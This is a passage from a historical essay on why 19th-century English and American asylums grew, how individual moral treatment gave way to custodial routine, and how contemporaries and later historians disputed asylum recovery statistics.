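Accumulation explains the 1850s well, but it cannot explain a whole century of growth, because in the model the number of patients almost stops rising after thirty years. In England and Wales, the number of people officially known to be insane rose from 36,762 in 1859 to 110,713 in 1902, or from one person in 536 to one in 301, and almost all of the increase was among paupers. Raftery (1993), in *The Economics of Psychiatric Services in the UK and Ireland, 1845-1985*, found that more people entered the hospitals than left them until about 1955. For admissions to stay ahead that long, either the asylums had to admit more people relative to the population or their patients had to stay longer.

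People argued about this at the time. In *Are There More Lunatics Than Formerly?* (1887), the physician Hack Tuke, Samuel Tuke's son, distinguished "existing" lunacy from "occurring" lunacy, which epidemiologists now call prevalence and incidence. He thought that better care had led to an enormous accumulation of patients, and that nobody had proved a rise in new cases. According to *The Lunacy Blue Book* (1893), the Commissioners also found more incurable people among those admitted than in earlier years. If, as a result, fifty of every hundred patients became long-stay instead of forty, the asylum in the model would eventually hold 525 people instead of 430.

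The American physician Edward Jarvis believed that insanity itself was increasing. In 1852 he called it part of "the price we pay for civilization", because modern life brought more ambition and disappointment. The psychiatrist Edward Hare later made a more careful case for a real increase, based on the rise in first admissions between 1850 and 1900. Raftery tested Hare's theory against the national figures and could not rule it out. But first admissions would also rise if doctors began certifying people they had once left alone, such as the forgetful old people on Huxley's list.

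Andrew Scull put forward the best-known social explanation in *Museums of Madness* (1979). He argued that a market economy excluded people who could not work from family and community life, and that asylums became a place to put "inconvenient people". In his account, doctors who specialised in madness encouraged this because they wanted income and status. John Walton then studied who entered the Lancaster asylum in the mid-nineteenth century. According to the Open University's *Social factors in the growth of the asylum*, he found that more than half of the admissions involved drink, violence, deep depression or suicidal behaviour, and little sign that families sent people away for failing to earn. Walton called these patients "impossible people", whose relatives had turned to the asylum as a last resort.

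Some patients wanted to enter the asylum. *Household Words* describes a young woman in Derbyshire who had repeated attacks of insanity and lived fourteen miles from the nearest one. When she felt another attack coming on, she left home at four o'clock one wet morning and followed the railway line through several tunnels to the asylum. She was afraid of being ill at home, where people treated her badly.

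Walton's evidence is strong against the idea that families casually got rid of awkward relatives. It is weaker against Scull's broader claim, because long hours of work away from home could have made families run out of patience sooner. Murphy's research in east London also shows how much price affected where officials sent insane people. Parish officials willingly left them in the workhouse unless they were dangerous, and began to use Hanwell in earnest only when its charges fell well below those of the private madhouses.

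Grob's history of American hospitals casts doubt on another part of Scull's account, the ambition of the doctors. Grob found superintendents who pleaded for small hospitals and objected to many of the patients their communities sent. Evidence from Lancashire partly supports both historians. Asylum doctors there laid claim to every insane pauper in the 1850s, when their buildings were new, but tried to keep many of them out forty years later.

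Grob, whom drstevepsychiatry quotes, also thought that the change in the patients made growth harder to manage. A hospital with 400 or 500 people now had to look after the old, the chronically insane, the physically ill, alcoholics and insane criminals, as well as those who might still recover. Each group needed different care, and their needs often conflicted.

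## How individual care became routine

In the late 1850s Hanwell's two medical officers were responsible for 1,020 patients and nearly 200 staff. One ran the women's side, which held about 600 patients, and the governing magistrates pointed out that he had the matron to assist him. Arlidge replied that he had never before had to recognise a matron as an assistant medical officer. In theory each doctor still treated all of his patients, but the staff, stores and letters needed his attention every day, and a quiet patient who was slowly getting worse could go unnoticed.

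By the end of the century the superintendent was mainly an administrator. *Mental Physicians and Their Patients* (Russell, 1983), a study of English pauper asylums, gives the timetable that the physician Charles Mercier recommended in 1894. The superintendent dealt with reports and letters until half past ten, toured the wards until one, and then inspected the patients' midday meal. In the afternoon he saw patients whom the head attendant brought to him, visited any wards he had missed and inspected the staff. In an asylum of 900 patients, close to the average size by then, the morning tour left ten seconds for each patient. A patient who wanted longer had to go through the head attendant, which made it difficult to complain about an attendant.

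No law defined the superintendent's medical duties, so he could leave most of them to his assistants. In 1889 a committee of these assistants complained that the public still believed the superintendent observed and treated every patient, and called this a "pious fraud". Some of the medical attention had therefore passed to the assistants instead of disappearing. But the assistants had a "millstone of clerical work" of their own, and the junior ones usually left for better jobs once they had some experience.

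### The round

Arlidge describes a doctor's daily round in a very large asylum. The doctor had a mile or more of wards and offices to walk, and four or five hundred patients to keep in touch with. In each ward he asked the attendant whether there was anything to report. He looked right and left as he walked through to check that the floor was clean, and now and then inspected a bed. He said good morning to some of the patients. Unless the attendant had something to say about one of them, he went on to the next ward and did the same.

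The method depended on what Brown or Jones had noticed. If Brown had nothing to report, the doctor could not tell whether the patients were all well or Brown had missed the first signs of an illness. By the time Brown was sure something was wrong, it might be too late for treatment to do more than let the doctor sign a plausible death certificate and avoid an inquest. Arlidge insisted that avoidable deaths happened this way, though he did not say how many. He blamed the system rather than the doctors, who could not have done the round much better.

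Changes in a patient's mind were even easier to miss. Russell quotes the memoir of an anonymous former patient who got to know a man who was deaf and could not speak. The rest of the asylum took the man for an idiot and treated him badly, but once he trusted the writer, his intelligence was obvious. Discovering it took patience and some friendliness, but no medical training.

Doctors in large asylums also got less practice at treating acute insanity, the most difficult part of their work. Arlidge thought physicians learned to treat it by seeing many cases, and in a large asylum recent cases were rare among hundreds of chronic ones. A new patient there got less of the doctor's time, and the doctor had less experience with cases like his.

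### Cleanliness and quiet

An overworked superintendent could still keep the wards clean, the food plentiful and the patients reasonably quiet. Arlidge says that such men fell back on general routine because nothing else would keep the asylum running, and came to regard recoveries as "casual successes or undesigned coincidences". A doctor or visiting magistrate walking through a ward could see that the floor was swept and the patients were silent, but he could not tell that way whether a silent patient was recovering or had given up.

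Patients at the West Riding asylum in Yorkshire got up at six. In another asylum that Russell describes, a bell sent the working parties out at nine, and they came back at eleven for bread and cheese. Dances, concerts and cricket also followed a timetable. At an asylum dance in the 1850s, the journalist Andrew Wynter watched everyone hurry off to bed when somebody blew a shrill note at exactly nine, in the middle of a dance. Mercier complained that in some asylums the dance had to wait until the superintendent finished his dinner, or the cricket match until his cows had left the pitch.

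The rules applied to everyone, whatever their effect on a particular patient. The staff kept men and women apart, so for well over a year they did not let the anonymous memoirist meet his wife, who was in the same asylum. When the two came across each other in the grounds, she ran into his arms. The superintendent was furious that her husband had not pushed her away, and threatened to confine him to the building if it happened again.

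The parts of moral treatment that suited large numbers of patients survived best. *Dr. Conolly on the Management of Lunatic Asylums*, a review of a book by Hanwell's best-known physician, reports that 219 of the 418 men at Hanwell had work, 75 of them in the gardens or on the farm. Of the 314 women who worked, 178 did needlework and 69 were in the laundry. Work had been central at the York Retreat too, but attendants there chose it to suit a patient's mood. Needlework is unlikely to have been the right treatment for all 178 women, but it supplied the asylum with clothes and sheets.

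Historians call this custodial care: keeping patients fed, clean, safe and orderly without treating them individually. It was much better than a workhouse ward or being chained, and it was a reasonable aim for people nobody knew how to cure. In 1876 the official returns classed only about 7 per cent of the insane as curable. But once a doctor had classed a patient as incurable, he had little reason to look for signs that he was wrong.

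### The attendants

Since the doctors could not know the patients, the asylum depended on the attendants. At the West Riding asylum, a nurse earned £12 or £13 a year in the early 1860s and £17 in 1890, with board and lodging. Men earned about twice as much. According to Russell, attendants still worked about seventy hours a week in 1912, and at Lancaster in 1896 some worked twenty hours and then had four hours' rest. Many slept in rooms next to the wards, where disturbed patients kept them awake. Mercier estimated that a third of attendants left every year, taking with them what they had learned about the patients.

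The historian John Walton thinks the pay was better than a domestic servant's, and one asylum called its own rates liberal. But *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year*, a review of asylum reports, records the Commissioners in Lunacy objecting to wages of £21 to £28 for men and £16 to £22 for women. Arlidge observed that such wages attracted the kind of young women who became housemaids and kitchenmaids. Much of their asylum work was cleaning, polishing, making beds and serving meals. He suggested copying the London hospitals, where "sisters" nursed the patients and other women did the cleaning.

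Most attendants also had no training. A few superintendents gave lectures in the 1840s and 1850s, but the doctors' association did not publish a handbook for attendants until 1885, and regular training and examinations began in 1890. Until then attendants learned on the job, often from colleagues who had been there for a few months. Arlidge found that young female attendants were shy about reporting illness, so the doctor might not hear about an illness that one of them had noticed.

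When something went wrong, the authorities held the attendants responsible. In 1876 an attendant gave a handkerchief to a patient who had a cold and was not listed as suicidal. The patient hanged himself with it, and the attendant was blamed for neglect because handkerchiefs were against the rules. After a case like that, a sensible attendant would follow the rules and keep the doors locked, since he would not be disciplined if patients were bored as a result.

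Superintendents constantly complained about their attendants. One was horrified by the "brutal and illiterate instruments" he worked through, and *Asylums of the World*, a book review, quotes the same complaint about the "inefficiency of their instruments". *Between Emotional Involvement and Professional Detachment* describes Dutch doctors condemning their "uncivilised" attendants while low pay and bad conditions drove staff away. Russell suspects that in England these attacks covered up the doctors' failure to find cures. He also argues that size alone does not explain the routine, because a large asylum might have worked better if the superintendent had given his staff real responsibility, though he has no example of one that tried this. Still, higher wages alone would not have given attendants more say in how patients were treated.

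### Too few hands

In *Construction of Hospitals for the Insane* (1884), J. C. Spray, who ran the Cook County Hospital for the Insane in Illinois, argued that American asylums had too few attendants. New York City's hospitals considered one attendant per fourteen patients the minimum, while British county asylums preferred one per eleven. In an asylum of 1,000 patients, that is a difference of about twenty attendants. Spray wrote that when there were only enough attendants for routine duties, they could not get patients to work or calm them down, so they had to restrain more of them. Overworked attendants were also less cheerful and less forgiving. Spray traced some of the cruelty in American asylums to attendants being left alone with too many patients for too many hours.

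This is plausible, but his comparison with Britain doesn't prove it. British doctors had campaigned against mechanical restraint for decades, while most American superintendents thought abolishing it was naive, so Britain would probably have used less restraint even with the same staffing. The British ratio didn't prevent cruelty either. Between 1860 and 1880 the West Riding asylum dismissed 21 of its 567 male attendants for cruelty, a count that includes only those it caught. The asylum on Rat Island in the Leeward Islands had only seventy patients and one attendant for every five, yet 29 patients died there in a year when it admitted 49 people.

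Doctors in British asylums also gave excitable patients chloral, morphia and bromide to keep them quiet. F. Pritchard Davies of the Kent asylum called this chemical restraint. In 1881 he wrote that it was going out of use, as mechanical restraint had, and that he hoped it would soon be just as obsolete. He stopped using these drugs in his own asylum, so they were not simply necessary for running a large one.

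### Treatment as punishment

Using a treatment to punish patients is different from restraining them because there are too few staff. At the Retreat, attendants needed the superintendents' permission before they could punish a patient with restraint or seclusion. In the asylums Russell studied, attendants could use the shower-bath and the seclusion room to control awkward patients, and many could also get at the drugs. Officially, nobody punished patients, because the insane could not help what they did. But an attendant could tell the doctor that a patient had needed special treatment, and the doctor, who had not been there, usually had only the attendant's word for it. Montagu Lomax, an asylum doctor, wrote that attendants had many ways to "get even with a patient" without risking dismissal.

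Much of this evidence comes from memoirs by former patients who were better educated than most, and Russell warns that poorer people may have minded asylum life less. One memoirist, Rachel Grant-Smith, refused a meal because she thought it contained a drug. By the time the doctor arrived she was willing to eat, but the nurse told her, "You've lost your chance", while he forced the food down her throat with a wedge and funnel.

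*Dirty Bread, Forced Feeding, and Tea Parties* (Kearin, 2020) traces a similar change at the Worcester State Hospital in Massachusetts. Its early superintendent, Samuel Woodward, wanted patients to eat in small dining rooms with people they knew, using proper crockery and knives and forks, because he believed good company at meals helped them behave well. As the hospital filled up, this became impossible. By 1904 the staff were serving more than a third of the patients from trays in the wards, and a few years later they had to put tables in the corridors. In the 1920s a cafeteria replaced the ward dining rooms, and the trustees now said it was good for patients to choose their own food.

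Food was also a reward. In the 1890s about fifty quiet, hard-working patients lived at the hospital's farm, where they had more freedom and better meals. The administrators hoped this would encourage other patients to behave.

Patients who refused to eat might starve if a doctor did nothing. W. A. F. Browne, a Scottish asylum physician, advised trying persuasion first. A patient who feared poison might accept a whole egg, a piece of fruit or some nuts, which are hard to tamper with. This took longer than using a tube, and somebody had to find out why the patient wasn't eating. Browne estimated that staff at the Crichton Royal Asylum had fed patients by force 9,000 times in twenty-six years, or almost once a day. He wrote that a single feeding was often enough to convince patients of "their utter helplessness". A doctor who uses the tube for that purpose is disciplining the patient, even if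 the feeding also keeps the patient alive.

In 1902 the Worcester nurses went on strike, partly over the food. They said it was rotten and that staff punished patients who refused it by force-feeding them. The trustees denied that the food was bad, but admitted to serving a cheap butter substitute and giving a special diet to private patients who paid more than five dollars. The strikers had reason to make the hospital look bad, but in 1913 the hospital's own matron said so much food went to waste because many patients did not like it, and she passed their complaints on to the chef.

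Kearin argues that psychiatrists tended to blame the hospital's failures on the patients, especially paupers and immigrants. Woodward wrote in 1847 that he found it hard to win the confidence of his Irish patients and had less success treating them. This was probably true, and it mattered because moral treatment depended on trust. But he blamed their insanity on drink, a lack of forethought and love of their native land. English superintendents blamed the attendants for similar failures. A doctor who believes his patients or staff have bad characters is less likely to ask whether he is running the hospital badly.

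### The patients object

Some former patients thought the treatment itself was wrong. *Advocacy or Folly* (Hervey, 1986) tells the history of the Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society, which a group of them and their supporters founded in 1845. The society's leading member was John Perceval, the son of a murdered prime minister. He had become severely psychotic in 1831 and spent about two years in two of England's best-regarded private asylums. He said that when he objected to his treatment at the first, the staff punished him with solitary confinement, a strait-jacket or a cold bath. His family had money and the asylum was well regarded, so the pressures on a county asylum cannot explain what happened to him.

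Perceval called the modern system "repression by mildness and coaxing, and by solitary confinement". He distrusted the calm that inspectors admired in asylums, because he thought the staff had crushed the patients first. In 1859 he told a parliamentary committee that patients rarely got to use their own will or judgement, and that this slowed their recovery. The Society wanted patients to have lawyers, a right of appeal and a say in their treatment. It objected that moral treatment, by setting out to re-educate the insane, treated them as children.

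Few people listened, and the Society probably never had more than fifty or sixty members. When former patients of Hanwell, Colney Hatch and the Surrey asylum described abuses at a public meeting in 1859, the *Morning Post* called their accusations "evidently false". *The Parliamentary Inquiry and Popular Notions Concerning the Treatment of Lunatics* mocked Perceval for not having read all 378 pages of the evidence to the committee. *An Appeal from Bethlehem* (1851) called him kind and benevolent but doubted that anyone had shown a need for his Society. Some of the accusations may well have been false, but a superintendent who no longer knew his patients could not easily tell which ones, and former patients found it hard to get anyone else to believe them.

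Perceval did not oppose all asylums. According to Hervey, he thought moral treatment worked best in small private ones, and that abuses in a public system would be harder to correct.

### Foucault's criticism

More than a century later, the French philosopher Michel Foucault made a similar argument about the Retreat itself. He claimed that the asylum presented middle-class standards of work, moderation and good manners as health. In his account, patients learned to watch and judge themselves by these standards, and the staff no longer needed chains because the patients restrained themselves. The Retreat's tea parties fit this description well, as does its practice of making a patient's treatment depend on his conduct.

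Other historians have found this too sweeping. Roy Porter, whom Kearin cites, pointed out that asylums varied widely, and that families, magistrates and local officials bargained with doctors over who entered them. Kearin's evidence suggests that Foucault described the doctors' aims better than their results. Doctors force-fed some patients for months or, in some cases, years, which would not have been necessary if those patients had learned to control themselves as the doctors wished.

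Even if Foucault was right about the Retreat, it was better than what came before. Spray tells of a woman who came to a Pennsylvania hospital after being chained in a dungeon for a time. She had a reputation for ferocity but soon became quiet. When somebody asked why she had been so wild before, she said, "Because they locked me up like a beast." She could have preferred the hospital to the dungeon and still had good reason to object to how the hospital controlled her.

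If moral treatment was coercive from the start, staff were already controlling patients when the Retreat had only thirty of them. The "decline" was then a loss of knowledge about each patient rather than a change from kindness to control. When one of the Retreat's patients shouted and threatened, Jepson knew the man well enough to sit with him instead of putting him in a strait-waistcoat. In a large asylum, an attendant with less time and less training usually decided how to respond. Being less well known was not always worse for the patient, however. Kearin cites the historian Ellen Dwyer, who found that patients working on the farm at New York's Willard Asylum could easily get away from the people supposed to watch them.

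## Whether growth caused the decline

People who blamed the size of asylums for the decline of moral treatment usually claimed both that growth destroyed individual care and that patients recovered less often once they had lost it. These claims need separate evidence. Any visitor could see whether a doctor stopped to talk to his patients, but a recovery rate depended on the superintendent's decisions about who had recovered and how to count them.

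The two best-known historians of American asylums, David Rothman and Gerald Grob, disagree about when the hospitals became custodial. Scull (1992) describes both accounts in *Mental Health Policy in Modern America*, a review that is very hostile to Grob. Rothman thought the asylum was a bad idea from the start. He found that by the 1850s hospitals were already overcrowded, had stopped sorting patients properly and had let work therapy lapse, while the staff used more restraint and harsher punishments. Grob had a higher opinion of the founders. In 1973 he wrote that after 1860 the growing number of chronic patients had almost wiped out the therapeutic aims of many hospitals. But in 1991 he dated the change to about 1890, when almshouses closed and sent their old and senile inmates to the hospitals. He now argued that before then most patients were acute cases who left within a year.

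Scull replies that asylums released only 25 to 45 per cent of each year's new patients within twelve months, or perhaps 50 to 55 per cent counting deaths and transfers. He seems to be right that Grob's earlier date fits the evidence better. Even if most new patients left quickly, those who stayed would soon have outnumbered them on the wards. Grob and Scull agree that chronic patients accumulated and that this changed the hospitals. Growth explains less in Rothman's view, because an institution that harmed its patients from the beginning could only get worse.

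### Too many patients or too few staff

The state hospital at Worcester, Massachusetts, opened in January 1833 with space for 120 patients. By December it was full and had turned away more than thirty applicants, according to its trustees' *First Annual Report Of The Trustees Of State Lunatic Hospital* (1833). *The First Worcester State Hospital* says that the strain undermined individual care and that a new addition had nearly doubled the hospital's capacity by 1836. Before the addition, Worcester had far fewer patients than Kirkbride's limit of 250, so crowding could harm care even in a hospital that wasn't especially large.

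Bethlem had the same problem without growing. In 1815 it had about 122 patients and seven keepers, two of whom also took turns working in the kitchen. Its physician, Thomas Monro, told a parliamentary committee that Bethlem used chains but that he used none in his private house, where he had forty-odd patients and as many servants. "The more keepers there are, the less necessity I should think for restraint," he said. Evers, in *Nineteenth Century Moral Treatment of Mental Illness Wore Many Hats* (2021), quotes this testimony as a sign that moral treatment had a good deal in common with ordinary care for the rich. Monro's private patients may have been easier to manage, but he was responsible for both places, so his opinions about insanity can't explain why he chained people in only one of them.

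Money therefore mattered separately from size. In 1847 the pauper asylum at Lancaster had one attendant for every twenty-five patients, while the York Retreat had one for every four. Lancaster could have kept a better ratio as it grew if the county had paid for more attendants, but it could not so easily have bought more of the superintendent's time.

Efforts to save money also caused some of the growth. The Worcester trustees complained that towns were sending them paupers with no legal settlement in Massachusetts, apparently because local officials believed that the state would then pay for their keep. In four cases, the keeper who delivered such patients admitted that he had worse ones at home. One person whom a court had committed as "furiously mad" could neither stand nor walk. The trustees asked for a law that would keep the towns liable, and warned that otherwise the hospital would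 soon hold mainly foreign paupers and incurables. The wish to save money thus gave towns a reason to send more patients, even as it gave the state a reason to hire few attendants.

### Theories of the brain

Another explanation is that doctors stopped believing in moral treatment. If insanity was a disease of the brain, social activities such as tea parties might do little to treat it. Luchins (1989), in *Moral treatment in asylums and general hospitals in 19th-century America*, attributes the decline partly to advances in scientific medicine and partly to changes in welfare services. Scull (1989), in *Social Order / Mental Disorder*, argues that physical theories of insanity helped doctors claim sole authority over the insane and shaped how they treated patients.

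But doctors had held physical theories of insanity long before moral treatment declined, and many easily combined the two. In the early nineteenth century, some relied on phrenology, which assigned different mental faculties to different parts of the brain. Scull, drawing on the historian Roger Cooter, explains that phrenology gave them a physical reason to use moral treatment as well as drugs. A doctor could believe that conversation and work exercised the healthy parts of a damaged brain.

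The more damaging theory was that insanity came from hereditary degeneration, which left little hope of a cure. It became influential late in the century, when the big asylums had been full for decades, so it can't have started the decline. But it may well have prolonged the decline, since a doctor who expects no recovery has less reason to study the patient.

There is some evidence that ideas could cause a decline in care without growth. Ticehurst, a private asylum in Sussex that the Newington family ran for four generations from 1792, never held more than about eighty patients. Its patients became increasingly upper-class, and by the middle of the nineteenth century it had extensive grounds and many staff. MacKenzie (1988), in *Psychiatry for the rich*, found that it cared for its chronic patients very well at that time but less well in the late Victorian and Edwardian years. MacKenzie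 links the change to degeneration theory and to a medical model that favoured dramatic results. Hayes Newington, who became joint proprietor in 1875, wanted his profession to concentrate its resources on acute cases.

MacKenzie warns against generalising from Ticehurst, a small and unusually rich asylum, where care slipped far less than in the county asylums with their ten-second visits. Yet Ticehurst and Bethlem together show that care could deteriorate in an asylum of any size, for lack of staff or hope. Showing that growth was not to blame would require an asylum of a thousand patients where somebody with authority still knew each of them well, and Russell had no example of one.

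### Woodward's recoveries

It is harder to tell whether this reduced recoveries, and much of the argument has been about Worcester. Its first superintendent, Woodward, was among the most admired practitioners of moral treatment in America. Only 32 of his first 164 patients recovered, but the group had been in the hospital for an average of six months, and more than half had come from jails, almshouses and houses of correction. About a third had been confined for between ten and thirty-two years. The trustees pointed out that the institutions with the most remarkable cures had accepted only the more hopeful cases.

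His results then improved, according to the figures in the *Tenth Annual Report of the State Lunatic Hospital, at Worcester, Massachusetts* and the *Twelfth Annual Report of the Trustees of the State Lunatic Hospital*.

| Worcester patients | Admitted | Recovered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1833 | 164 | 32 | 19.5% |
| 1833 to 1842 | 1,557 | 676 | 43.4% |
| 1833 to 1844 | 2,013 | 916 | 45.5% |
| 1844 only | 236 | 124 | 52.5% |
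| 1844, ill for less than a year | 127 | 93 | 73.2% |

Worcester's trustees said that in 1844 the hospital had been more crowded than ever and also more successful. Their account counts against the view that crowding quickly reduced recoveries. But Worcester had just built room for 150 more patients and ended the year with 263, barely over Kirkbride's limit, so its record can't show what happened in an asylum of a thousand.

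The last two rows of the table are more useful because they show that recovery depended heavily on how long a patient had been ill. If 93 of the year's 124 recoveries were recent cases, only 31 of the other 109 patients recovered, or 28 per cent. Just over half of the patients admitted in 1844 were recent cases. If only a quarter had been, Worcester's overall recovery rate would have been about 40 per cent instead of 52.5, with the same treatment.

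Other claims from the period were even higher. According to *Moral Therapy*, Woodward reported recoveries in 82 to 91 per cent of recent cases. *The American Medical Almanac, for 1841* gave 80 to 90 per cent for recent cases across New England, but noted that institutions defined "recent" differently. Kirkbride thought it safe to promise recovery in about 80 per cent of uncomplicated cases treated promptly. The rates may differ partly because doctors used different denominators. Woodward's 676 recoveries up to 1842 were 43 per cent of the patients he had admitted but 51 per cent of those he had discharged, because the first figure counts patients still in the hospital as failures.

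### Earle counts again

Pliny Earle, who ran the state hospital at Northampton, Massachusetts, attacked these figures in the 1870s, though he did not oppose moral treatment. He was a friend of the Tukes, and according to Frosch, in *Pliny Earle, M.D., 1809–1892*, his own patients had work, schooling and entertainment, with few restraints. He objected to how hospitals calculated the figures. As a review of his book, *The Curability of Insanity* (January 1887), explains, they divided the number of patients discharged as cured by the number of admissions, so a person who came back and recovered again counted as another cure.

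Suppose an asylum treats ten people. One woman comes in four times, and the doctors discharge her as recovered each time. Three other people come in once and recover, and six come in once and don't. That makes thirteen admissions and seven recoveries, a rate of 54 per cent. But only four of the ten people ever recovered, which is 40 per cent. If the woman falls ill again after her fourth discharge, only three of the ten are still well.

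Earle found real patients like this. *Practical Medicine*, an 1877 digest of medical papers, reports that 87 people at the Friends Asylum accounted for 274 recoveries, and that one of them had recovered 15 times. At Worcester, seven people accounted for 92 recoveries, and one of them had recovered 22 times. Two of the seven died in the hospital, and a third was still there and considered hopelessly insane. Earle thought rivalry between superintendents had encouraged this way of counting.

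At a large hospital, a few such patients changed the overall rate very little. Woodward's 916 recoveries and 2,013 admissions give a rate of 45.5 per cent. If all seven patients had made their last stays by 1844, an assumption that exaggerates their effect, counting each of them once would remove 85 recoveries and 99 admissions and lower the rate to 43.4 per cent.

Readmissions in general could have mattered much more. In Earle's figures they made up 694 of 2,949 admissions to Worcester, which leaves 2,255 separate people. At Woodward's recovery rate, the 2,949 admissions would have produced about 1,340 recoveries. If every readmission ended in recovery, only about 29 per cent of people recovered on their first stay. If none did, the figure was about 60 per cent, which is higher than the rate Earle was criticising, because the excluded readmissions would all have been failures. Earle was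 right that hospitals should count people rather than admissions. But without knowing how the readmissions ended, nobody can say whether the correction lowers the rate, or by how much.

According to *Practical Medicine*, Earle believed that no more than 10 per cent of insane people were curable, and then only with early treatment. The counting argument does not lead to so low a number. A second review with the same title, *The Curability of Insanity* (March 1887), instead concluded from his statistics that insanity was a curable disease and that hospitals saved the state money.

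### Bockoven's defence

In the twentieth century the psychiatrist J. Sanbourne Bockoven defended Woodward's results in *Moral Treatment in American Psychiatry* and accused Earle of misusing statistics. His best evidence was a long follow-up of Woodward's patients, which addresses Earle's main worry that the recoveries didn't last. Bockoven's figures, given in a table in *The Patients' Reality*, show that 48 per cent of 1,173 patients from the years 1833 to 1846 had never relapsed after more than forty years. Worcester had admitted over 2,000 people by 1844, so the 1,173 were presumably those Woodward had discharged as recovered.

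*Moral Therapy*, which comes from an advocacy group, gives a higher figure, reporting that a later investigator named Park found no further episodes in over 58 per cent of Woodward's recovered patients. The two percentages may describe the same people. Forty-eight per cent of 1,173 is about 563, which is 58 per cent of about 970, so the figures would agree if Park had traced only about 970 of the patients.

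Woodward's overall recovery rate was 45.5 per cent of admissions. If 48 to 58 per cent of those recoveries were permanent, then roughly 22 to 26 of every hundred admissions led to a lasting recovery. That is more than twice what Earle thought possible, but far below the 80 or 90 per cent that superintendents had advertised, which covered only recent cases.

Even this estimate is probably too high. A patient who moved to Ohio and fell ill there might seem permanently well to someone searching in Massachusetts, and one who died a year after leaving had little time to relapse. No one followed a similar group of people who had stayed at home. Evers puts spontaneous recovery at about 10 per cent, but that figure is no better supported than the others.

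Later writers have not settled the dispute in Bockoven's favour. Evers distrusts the old recovery rates from every source and cites Earle's suspicion that they mostly reflected the superintendents' optimism. One doctor could call half of a set of patients recovered while another called a tenth of them cured. But *In the Long Run*, a blog post on asylum history, calls the pessimism that followed Earle almost as unjustified as the earlier enthusiasm. It cites Arthur Mitchell, who followed 1,297 Scottish patients from 1858 to 1870 and found that 44.9 per cent of those discharged stayed sane, which is close to the lower figure for Worcester. Bockoven's accusation is fair about Earle's 10 per cent and his fondness for extreme cases, but it doesn't show that the old method of counting was reliable.

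The exaggerated promises may also have done harm. According to the US National Library of Medicine, in *Pliny Earle*, small hospitals had reported cure rates as high as 90 per cent. After Earle discredited these figures, many doctors concluded that most of their patients would never recover. But Earle published his criticism in the 1870s, and by Rothman's account the wards had been deteriorating since the 1850s. The doctors' pessimism, like degeneration theory, therefore came too late to have started the decline.

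### Why recoveries fell

Earle also collected better evidence that recoveries really did fall. He compared twenty American institutions' second five years of operation with their most recent five.

| Twenty institutions | Admissions | Recoveries | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second five years | 14,516 | 6,689 | 46.08% |
| Last five years | 24,383 | 8,354 | 34.26% |

The recovery rate at the state hospital in Maine also fell, from 48.6 per cent in 1846–50 to 36.6 per cent in 1871–75. Both sets of figures count cases instead of people, so double counting can't easily explain the difference unless repeat recoveries became much less common.

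Patients may have recovered less often because they got less attention. The psychiatrist Henry Maudsley went further in 1871 and said that one effect of asylums was "to make permanent lunatics". But two other explanations are possible even if the treatment got no worse.

Doctors may have become stricter about whom they called recovered. In one year in the early 1850s, Utica admitted 366 patients and discharged 112 as cured, or 31 per cent. The superintendent, Dr Benedict, said the proportion was lower than usual because "we have been cautious in pronouncing a case recovered". Earle reported the remark in *American Institutions for the Insane* (1855). If caution could noticeably lower one hospital's rate in a single year, growing caution across the profession could have lowered Earle's averages by several points.

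The patients may also have been harder to cure. Between Earle's two periods the twenty institutions admitted 9,867 more patients and recorded 1,665 more recoveries. If the original 14,516 would have recovered at the same rate as before, a recovery rate of 17 per cent among the additional patients would explain the whole fall. Woodward's older cases recovered at 28 per cent, and Worcester classed only 8 of its 225 patients with dementia as curable, compared with 673 of 999 with mania, so a mixture of long-standing cases and patients with dementia could easily have recovered at 17 per cent. But the totals would be the same if every patient's chance of recovery had dropped by a quarter.

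The timing rules out some versions of this explanation. The large transfers of old people from almshouses that Grob describes began around 1890, after Earle had published his figures. They could explain why hospitals looked hopeless in 1900, but not why recoveries had already fallen by the 1870s. Long-standing illness fits the dates better, since Worcester's trustees were complaining about it in 1833. General paralysis, a late form of syphilis that was then incurable, would also have lowered the recovery rate wherever it became more common among new patients, but Earle's totals don't count it separately.

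Some of the lowest recovery rates are calculated as a share of residents rather than admissions. Scull cites figures from Utica showing that after 1856 recoveries never exceeded 16 per cent of resident patients, and that by 1890 they were below 11 per cent. But the resident population includes patients who failed to recover in earlier years. In the model asylum with 100 admissions a year and 430 residents, sixty recoveries a year would be 60 per cent of admissions but only 14 per cent of residents. Utica's figures clearly show that chronic patients had accumulated there, but not that a new patient had a worse chance of recovery than before.

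### Did attention buy cures?

Scull used Ticehurst, a private asylum for wealthy patients, to argue that paying for more individual attention didn't improve a patient's chance of recovery. In *Museums of Madness* he wrote that rich Victorians could buy their relatives more attention and more eminent psychiatrists, "but not more cures". If he was right, the county asylums may have lost few recoveries by giving up individual attention.

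Ticehurst's recovery rates are hard to compare with those of the county asylums because their patients were different. A wealthy family could afford to nurse somebody at home for years and turn to Ticehurst only when that had failed. It could also pay to keep an incurable relative there for life. County asylums admitted people who were delirious with drink and quickly got better, which raised their recovery rates. These differences would make Ticehurst look worse than it was. But the counties also had to accept the dying and the very old, which would make Ticehurst look better. Nobody can tell from the raw rates which effect was larger. In *Rich and mad in Victorian England*, Turner used Ticehurst's detailed casebooks to reassess more than 600 admissions by modern diagnostic criteria. A fair test of Scull's argument would need the same work on a county asylum, and then a comparison of patients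 with the same diagnosis and length of illness.

MacKenzie objects that Scull underestimated how many patients left Ticehurst, and that he was wrong to judge it by cures. Families hoped for recovery but knew that considerate nursing was often the most they could expect, and they mostly got it. Figures from Worcester's first year support this. About a hundred of the patients tended to attack people when they arrived, but by December no more than twelve did. The number who habitually tore off their clothes fell from forty to eight. The trustees had good reason to present their new hospital favourably, but violence and nakedness are easier to observe than sanity. Since only thirty-two patients had recovered, many of those who had calmed down must still have been insane. A loss of individual care could have made life much worse for such people without changing the recovery rate.

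### Evers's revision

Evers doubts that recoveries collapsed. He pooled published rates from 1750 to 1900 and found them much the same before and during moral treatment, at roughly 40 to 45 per cent. The rates seemed to drift downward after about 1860, but no trend line he fitted had a correlation above 0.2, so none accounted for more than 4 per cent of the variation. By 1900 hospitals were typically reporting recovery rates of no more than a third. Evers points out that this is still about three times his figure for spontaneous recovery, and he does not think it suggests that the profession had given up.

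Figures from individual hospitals support his view. Butler Hospital in Rhode Island opened in 1848. Of the patients who left or died over the next thirty-five years, about 35 per cent were cured, 30 per cent had improved, 15 per cent had not improved and 20 per cent had died. In England, the Worcester county asylum held 1,099 patients at the end of the century, about forty too many, and had recently had an outbreak of dysentery. Yet *The Story of the Insane from Year to Year* gives its recoveries as 32.3 per cent of admissions, not far below Butler's rate.

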